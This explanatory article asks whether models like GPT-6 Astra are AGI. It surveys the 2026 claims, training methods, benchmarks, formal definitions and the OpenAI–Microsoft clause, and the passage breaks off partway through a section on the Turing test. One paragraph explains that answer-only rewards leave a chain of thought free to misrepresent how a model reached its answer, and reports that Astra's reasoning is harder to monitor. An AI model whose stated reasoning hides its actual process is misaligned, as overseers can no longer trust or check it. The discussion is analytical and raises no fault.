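# Are Large Reasoning and Action Models AGI? The Label and the Tests of Human-like Reasoning

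## The systems, and the claim that they are AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad ability at roughly the human level. A narrow system, such as a chess engine or a spam filter, is built or tuned for one task or a small family of tasks. Nobody has settled how broad an AGI's ability must be, or which humans set the level. This hardly mattered for most of the term's history, because no machine came close. It matters now because large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can write, translate, program and prove theorems, and they increasingly operate other software on their own. Some people who build and study these models now hold that they are AGI. Others reply that high scores on particular tests do not show this, or that the systems do not reason as people do.

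### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president and cofounder, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He now called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

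The fullest record of Brockman's view is *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which the technology newsletter Stratechery recorded before the launch and published the day after it. He is vaguer there than the headlines suggest. He does say "we're into the AGI era now", but read closely, his claim is a forecast about when most people will agree to use the word. He says the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next, and he does not describe that threshold. He also recalls that OpenAI's founders once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, and says that events have not gone that way.

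Brockman based his claim mainly on "computer use", Astra's ability to work a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he saw it as a possible start of the AGI era. He also posted that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle environments. The foundation that runs the test wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

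OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as a poorly defined and irrelevant marketing term.

Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X on Sunday 6 September that AGI had arrived. He runs Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trains its models. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report, *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), the post congratulated OpenAI on getting from ChatGPT to o1 (its first reasoning model) to Astra in four years. In a reply, he added that 400,000 more of the chips were about to come online. He had said much the same about AGI in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, but the September post did not mention the test Fridman had proposed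 then. Fortune (2026) explains that the test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion.

Four days later the AGI Society, a research association that predates the current AI boom, reviewed both men's remarks. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

### The first objections

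Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Huang did have one, since Nvidia had just announced quarterly revenue of $96 billion, nearly all of it dependent on demand for AI. But the missing definition is the more serious complaint, because people with an incentive are sometimes right.

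Forrester, a consultancy, made the same complaint about Marcus. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have a list of ten tasks, and they would accept a system that managed eight as strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults have done. Forrester argues that critics are moving the goalposts from AGI towards superintelligence. That criticism is fair for some of the tasks, but it doesn't supply the definition that Huang left out.

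*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), an article in Information Age, the magazine of Australia's computer society, reports the views of Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute. Walsh said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction. He also thinks that the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test for it.

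Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's two published definitions of AGI. The company's charter describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes the threshold depend on what labour markets pay for. Elsewhere OpenAI refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what tasks, and with what tools. She says a high benchmark score can show strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself establish a different category of intelligence. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI, because no stable definition exists to judge it by, but her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can yet say whether it has.

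The charter definition at least makes economic work relevant evidence. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of such work. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, tried a model on a more modest task, moving his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg that it finished the job, but that he sat "babysitting it for three hours". The model was GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

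### From language model to reasoning model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In training, a program feeds the network real text and computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

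A network that predicts the last line of a physics solution well must have learned something that works like knowledge of physics, even though this procedure doesn't explicitly teach facts or logic. The same is true of every other subject people write about. Developers then turn the network into a chatbot by training it further on examples of helpful replies.

A chatbot of this kind is weak at problems that take many steps. The network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if it must answer straight away, the whole calculation has to fit into one pass through the network. If it writes out the steps first, it can use each intermediate result in the next step, much as a person uses scrap paper. This written working is called a chain of thought, and a large reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long one before it answers.

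Many developers begin by training the model to imitate worked solutions. The larger step is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. Suppose the model writes eight attempts at one problem, and two end in the right answer. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training then makes the tokens of the good attempts more probable and those of the bad attempts less probable, in proportion to how far each attempt's reward is from the average: 0.75 above for the good ones and 0.25 below for the bad ones. After many problems, the model more often does things that tend to precede correct answers, such as trying a second method or working backwards to check a result.

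This recipe matters to the argument about AGI because it works best where answers are easy to check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and it is an open question how far the gains extend beyond them. The checker in this example also grades only the final answer. An attempt with muddled reasoning and a lucky correct answer gets the full reward, so the reward doesn't require the chain of thought to show accurately how the network reached its answer. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps than its predecessor, and gives this as one reason it finds Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

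### From words to actions

A language model outputs only tokens. It becomes an action model when software around it treats some of those tokens as commands, carries them out, and feeds the results back as input. For example, it might be told to change the phone number in a customer's record (Ms Okafor, account 7731), a small office job of the type OpenAI advertises for Astra.

1. The software sends the model the instruction and a picture of the screen. The model outputs a command to click at a certain position, where the search box is.
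2. The software performs the click and sends a new picture. The model outputs a command to type "Okafor".
3. The next picture shows two customers with that name. The model outputs a click on the row with account 7731.
4. The model outputs the commands that enter the new number and press "Save". The picture that comes back contains a red message: the number needs a country code.
5. The model adds the code and saves again. The screen now shows a confirmation, so the model outputs a message that the job is done, and the loop stops.

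Step 4 shows why feedback matters, since a model that wrote all its commands in advance would have failed there without any sign of it. Step 3 shows the danger of an unnoticed mistake, because if the model had picked the other Okafor, every later step would have gone smoothly and the result would have been wrong. Small error rates also compound. If each step of a fifty-step job succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake can be undone, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). Much of the progress in action models therefore lies in noticing errors and recovering from them.

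The same job can take a single step if the customer database accepts function calls, which are commands in a fixed format that one program sends to another. The model then outputs one line with the name of the function, the account and the new number. Brockman told Stratechery that the past two years were a "connector era" of this sort, in which somebody had to write a special link for each piece of software, and models couldn't use programs without one. A model that works from the screen needs no special links, which is why he considers computer use so important. In robots, the commands move joints and grippers. "Reasoning model" and "action model" name two kinds of training, and one network can have both, as Astra does.

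### Harnesses and benchmarks

The software in that example is a harness. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, how long it can run, and what it remembers. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns during use has to be stored as text that the harness saves and shows to it again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Stratechery's interviewer asked whether such note-taking is enough or whether AGI needs a model that keeps learning. Brockman regards the choice between notes and weights as a detail, as long as the whole system can learn from its user and adapt.

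A test score depends on both the model and its harness. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. More help from the harness is not always better. Brockman says that many of the instructions OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote to guide earlier models now make Astra perform worse.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. OSWorld 2.0 consists of jobs to be done on a computer desktop. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, using a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. The scores include partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of jobs that Astra finished. OpenAI's tables also list the best result at any effort setting, which may not be the setting that a customer pays for. OpenAI discloses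 all of this, and none of it is improper, but it means the score doesn't show that Astra can do about three quarters of office work.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. Few people adopted the phrase. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays on thinking machines, and Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, independently suggested the same phrase. It gave a name to a small group of researchers who felt that their field had shrunk to narrow systems. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel tells Musser that talk of building real thinking machines had marked you as "a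 nutcase" in the 1990s.

The original contrast was between general and narrow, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still draws this contrast. He argues that breadth is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but rather bad. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote that AGI had already arrived, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

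Other veterans disagree. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, while today's models take in most of the internet. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. These people disagree mainly about whether "AGI" refers to breadth, efficiency in learning, or originality, and much less about what the models can do.

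### Four different claims

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating four claims: that a system got a high score, that it has a skill, that its ability is general, and that it reasons as people do. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a score can establish only the first.

A high score shows only how one model performed with one harness on one set of tasks. To establish a skill, evaluators must show that the model also succeeds on similar tasks it has not seen before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The new flaws may be harder, so the gap does not measure how much Astra relied on memory. Astra's 39.0% is not a poor result, since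 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra does have the skill, but its perfect score on the first version did not show how strong that skill is.

A model can have many skills without having general ability, because a company can train it for a hundred kinds of task and get a hundred narrow successes. To show general ability, a model must succeed on kinds of task that nobody prepared it for, and testers must also look for the places where it fails. A long table of benchmark scores is weaker evidence, partly because the benchmarks have no common scale. Astra scores 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. It may be better at mathematics than at office work, or a high score may just be harder to get on the second test. We would need the scores of suitable people on both tests to tell which.

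A system could be fully general without reasoning like a human. Brain damage can take away a person's language but leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, the lack of separation that he thinks makes them general also makes them unlike us. Testing whether a model reasons like a human requires evidence about its process, including which mistakes it makes, how it handles altered versions of familiar problems, and what happens inside the network while it works. Correct answers are not enough, because a calculator and a schoolchild both get 56 for seven times eight.

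## Criteria proposed for calling a system AGI

Brockman and Huang named no threshold for AGI, but researchers, companies and lawyers had already proposed several. Some are equations, and one went into a contract worth billions of dollars. Because they measure different things, people who agree about what GPT-6 Astra does can still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

### Universal intelligence

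Shane Legg, who helped to give AGI its name, published a formal definition of intelligence in 2007 with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence*, turns that sentence into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
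- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards. A maze is one, and so is a game of chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
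- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. An agent that can only play chess scores almost nothing, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

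The formula has no pass mark, so using it as a criterion for AGI would require somebody to choose a score, such as that of a typical person. Nobody can calculate that score, because no program can work out K for every environment. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a practical substitute, which the AGI Society describes as a test that uses automatically generated environments and suits agents of different levels and speeds.

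Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, raises the more awkward problem that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. On a suitably odd machine, the shortest programs could be the ones for environments a particular agent is good at. Bennett cites a proof that the choice of machine can make any agent count as optimal.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

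François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy it with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, a system's credit for one task is:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

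Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, averaged over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with), its experience (the relevant information it takes in while learning) and generalisation difficulty (how much the test differs from anything it practised on). Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure. On this view, an AGI acquires skills at least as efficiently as a person does, over a similarly wide range of tasks.

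Applying this to language models requires deciding whether to count their training. A model may solve a new puzzle in fewer moves than a person, but it has first read much of the internet. The model looks very efficient if only the moves count, but it may look much worse if relevant training counts too. Nobody knows how to measure how much of the training text is relevant to a given puzzle. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's exact measure relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so testers use ARC-AGI as a stand-in.

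### An artificial scientist

Bennett mainly objects that both measures treat intelligence as a property of software alone. The same software can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the environment that determines what counts as success. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a mild example, since only the harness changed.

Bennett starts from Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and applies it to the whole system, including its body. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and judge when to stop exploring and use what it knows. He also wants it to learn from little data and use little energy.

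Bennett's rule for comparing two systems is that A is more adaptable than B if A can complete every task B can, and others besides. This avoids having to weigh tasks against one another, but it often gives no ranking. Astra solves mathematics problems that almost no scientist could solve, but it can't pipette a sample as any biologist can, so neither can complete all of the other's tasks. Today's models are far above the human level in some areas and below it in others, so the rule will usually leave them unranked against people. It can still be used to show that they do not yet equal a scientist at everything a scientist does.

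### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposes a grid that classifies systems by generality (narrow or general) and level of performance. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a translation system is compared with people who can translate.

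The grid classifies Deep Blue, the chess computer, as a narrow Virtuoso and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and Superhuman. Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at Emerging AGI, and thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most people meant by "AGI". To qualify as Competent AGI, a system must reach the median at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It doesn't need a body, and the framework grades autonomy on a separate scale.

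The framework describes the qualities a good set of tests should have but doesn't supply the tests, so two people who fully accept it can still place the same model at different levels.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms. It requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which excludes any that need constant supervision, and to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which excludes any that only match them. The charter makes no exception for manual work, so it may also exclude systems without a body.

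In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare this wording with other companies' definitions. Google defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft describes it as the point at which an AI can match people at all tasks. A model that equalled people at desk work but couldn't lift a box might count as AGI under Google's definition but not under OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

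Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, has suggested a way to measure the economic criterion. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. When AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI. But hiring depends on more than ability. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone could measure the economic criterion if legal or ethical objections slowed the use of a system. For example, a model might be able to prescribe medicines well in a country that forbids it from doing so.

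### The Microsoft clause

This definition also had a legal use for seven years. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so someone would have to decide when a technology counted as AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract uses the charter's wording almost exactly. Musk argued in the suit that GPT-4 and two later versions of it were already a form of AGI, which would have put them outside the licence.

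A later test was financial. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to these, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder reports that the companies added the test in 2023 under the name "Sufficient AGI", and that OpenAI's board only had to determine that the system was capable of such profits. The common summary, "AGI means $100 billion in profit", is therefore not quite accurate. Microsoft had to approve the method. These details come from press reports, whereas the later changes appear in OpenAI's own announcements.

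The profit test is a strange measure of intelligence, because profits depend on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity. It makes more sense as a contract term, since it protected Microsoft's return. Under the older terms, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) lists what depended on AGI:

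- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to sell access to its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would last until AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, even for models built after AGI. The announcement does not name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

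Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the reason for having a contractual definition of AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, are capped at a fixed total, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so Willison was making an inference when he called the AGI clause dead. Quartz (2026) read the terms the same way, and Brockman's remark in September that the word no longer triggered anything in a contract supports this reading.

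### The criteria applied to GPT-6 Astra

The table applies each criterion to the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September 2026. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 measured the scores on that test, and OpenAI reported the rest itself. The first row reflects Agüera y Arcas's view that breadth alone is enough to call a system AGI.

| Criterion | What would meet it | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
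|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (Agüera y Arcas) | Ability in many fields, at any level | Works on mathematics, code, desktop software and much else | Yes, and so were the chatbots of 2023 |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No pass mark | Nobody can calculate the score | None |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Learns new tasks as efficiently as people | Fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Yes for these puzzles if its training doesn't count; otherwise open |
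| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | Adapts as generally as a human scientist | Can formalise proofs; has no body for laboratory work | No |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, without percentiles for skilled adults | At least Emerging; Competent is open |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most paid work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no measurement across paid work as a whole | Not shown |

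More testing would help with only some of these rows. Giving Astra and a sample of skilled adults the same few hundred tasks would largely settle whether Astra meets the criterion for Competent AGI. A trial across a fair sample of occupations would do the same for the charter's criterion. No experiment will decide whether a model's training should count against it in Chollet's formula, or whether broad but modest ability should be called AGI.

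In a longer comparison on 10 September 2026, the AGI Society stated that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The comparison draws on a 2020 conference survey of Turing's imitation game and several other older proposals. Steve Wozniak, a cofounder of Apple, suggested that a robot should walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs people do for pay. The Society's table cites evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Nobody has tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities.

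The Society also warns against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of the AGI declarations, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof shows a lot about what OpenAI can build, but people who call Astra AGI can credit it only with the formalisation and verification.

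### Judging the definitions

If the definitions disagree, one can ask which of them are fit for use. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, offers a procedure for this called DAF-AGI. Its purpose is to find definitions that could settle a public dispute, and it rates each one as high, partial or low on five criteria:

1. **Operationalisability:** can testers turn the definition into a test whose result competent people would accept?
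2. **Generality:** does it demand breadth, either across fields fixed in advance or in conditions that nobody prepared the system for?
3. **Autonomy:** does it state whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer will do, but silence counts against it.
4. **Reference standard:** does it specify what the system must match, such as which humans at which tasks?
5. **Stability:** does the same rule give comparable verdicts over time?

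A separate, unscored governance audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

Chollet's definition and the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the full range of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities, rate best. Both rate high on operationalisability, generality and reference standard, and partial on the other two criteria. *Levels of AGI* rates high on generality and autonomy and partial on the rest, while OpenAI's charter rates partial on all five. The everyday claim that a system is AGI because it beats people at many cognitive tasks rates worst. It is partial on operationalisability and low on everything else, mostly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people the system is compared with.

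Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that others would need to repeat it. A low mark means only that a definition is bad at settling disputes, so the definition could still be the most accurate account of intelligence. The high marks for Chollet's definition look generous because nobody can compute its formal measures. The marks belong instead to the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Aguilera Briones concedes may test an aptitude for that kind of puzzle. The verdicts on AI systems are also dated, since they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the next version reopen the question of whether AI systems meet Chollet's definition.

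The audit is the more original part, and the Microsoft clause shows why it is useful. At first, OpenAI had written the definition of AGI, stood to gain from declaring that it had been reached, and had the power to do so. The 2025 agreement gave outsiders a say in the declaration. This history is a good reason not to treat a company's own definition as a public standard, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have declared AGI dishonestly.

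### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. There is some precedent for this, since playing chess and holding a conversation both seemed like marks of general intelligence until machines could do them. Forrester makes a version of this charge in saying that Marcus now asks for superintelligence.

Dropping a test can be reasonable. Chess seemed to require general intelligence because the people who were good at it had general intelligence. Deep Blue then beat the world champion but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Changing a rule after seeing a result, and then applying the new rule to that same result, would be unfair. The stability criterion in DAF-AGI addresses this, because it covers whether testers set the threshold beforehand and apply changes only to later results.

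By that standard, the makers of ARC-AGI behaved well when they replaced their first version with a harder one, because they announced and explained the change, although scores on the two versions are no longer comparable. Marcus and Brundage's list of tasks also predates Astra, and Marcus didn't change it in September 2026, though one can object that it is too demanding. The other side has also changed its criteria. OpenAI began with a demanding economic definition, but its president now calls AGI a "spiritual concept".

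A better version of the complaint is that if a system already does most of what an educated adult gets paid to do, it seems perverse to withhold the term AGI because the system has poor long-term memory or struggles with contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument has force, but treats it as a reason to prefer one kind of definition over another. Its supporters should then argue for that choice openly and say what they stand to gain from it.

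### Whether "human-level" has a meaning

Johnson's question about which humans a system has to beat applies to almost every criterion above. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that it has no fixed answer, because people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or on how to combine the results. People also aren't general in any formal sense. They do well at tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and poorly at others, such as adding long columns of numbers.

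Majumdar proposes writing every AGI claim in the form AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, time, data and tools. Majumdar considers a claim that leaves these out undefined rather than false.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on μ. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 20% of household tasks. If nine tasks in ten are office tasks, its average is 87.5%. If the two kinds are equally common, its average is 57.5%. With a pass mark of 80%, the same system is AGI only in the first case.

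Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. If the criterion is a plain average score, this can happen only to systems close to the pass mark. When scores run from 0 to 1, changing 1% of the task mix moves the average by at most 0.01, so a system well above the pass mark still passes.

Even if "AGI" is a vague term, it can still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a man with no hair is bald. Fletcher and Khan point out that search engines have recalled facts better than any person for at least a decade, and nobody has called them AGI. At the other extreme, a machine that could learn any job as quickly as a gifted apprentice and then do it better than the best specialist would count as AGI under almost any definition. The term "human-level" also has clear cases when applied to a single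 task. If a system does worse than nearly every adult, or better than every expert, it doesn't matter which humans it is compared with.

The reply has a limit, because "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. Baldness depends mostly on hair, but the criteria for AGI measure several different things, including learning, paid work and rank among skilled adults. A system is therefore a clear case only if it meets every criterion or fails every one, as a pocket calculator does. Astra's results differ between criteria, so anyone who says it is or isn't AGI still has to say which criterion they mean.

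## Arguments from human-like behaviour across many tasks

People credit each other with general intelligence without using a formula or a pass mark. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that we should judge language models the same way, and that today's models would then count as AGI. This is the strongest case for the label so far. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They published the commentary in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, so their argument does not depend on that model.

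### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They don't try to fix an exact threshold, because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. We don't look inside their heads first, and we don't rely on any single test.
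3. We should not demand more of a machine than we demand of a person.
4. Current language models show ability in many fields (breadth) and perform strongly within them (depth).
5. General intelligence is the best explanation for this behaviour.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

Philosophers call the step from 4 to 5 an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's conclusion from a fever and a rash that a child has measles. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM* disputes the argument but restates it fairly, and lists the behaviour to be explained: models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and apply skills from one field to a distant one.

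Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that models have reached the first two levels, and that this is enough for general intelligence, because most people never revolutionise a science and we still call them intelligent. For the same reason, they don't require a system to be free of errors, master every field or work like a human brain.

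### Four objections and their answers

The article answers ten objections, four of which matter most. Philosophers examined several of the answers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models have no picture of the physical world by arguing that a "world model" requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this definition, a system has a world model of dropped glasses if it can predict what would have happened to a glass had it landed on carpet instead of tiles. Ali Hasan, one of the commenters, notes that this conflicts with an argument by the philosopher John Searle, which the article doesn't address. Searle imagined a man in a room who gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for arranging the symbols,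 but who understands no Chinese. If Searle is right, correct answers about dropped glasses don't show that a model understands glasses.

**Models have no goals of their own.** Chen and colleagues concede that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task, but argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner objects that a *general* intelligence may need to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example doesn't resolve this objection, because it shows only that a system without goals could be intelligent in some sense.

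**Models have no bodies.** Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They say that the demand for a body reflects a bias towards humans. Daniel Story finds this odd, because their own definition refers to the tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement. Chen and colleagues could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, but then the verdict on AGI depends on what counts as cognitive, which they don't define.

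**Models learn inefficiently.** Children learn a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. But the one who learned faster would probably also learn a new game faster. By Chollet's definition, that person is more intelligent, so the reply persuades only readers who already think that intelligence is skill.

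### The Turing-test experiment

The evidence for the lowest level includes an experiment from the same university. In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden woman and a hidden man who pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator makes mistakes as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and 70% many people think are part of the pass mark come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

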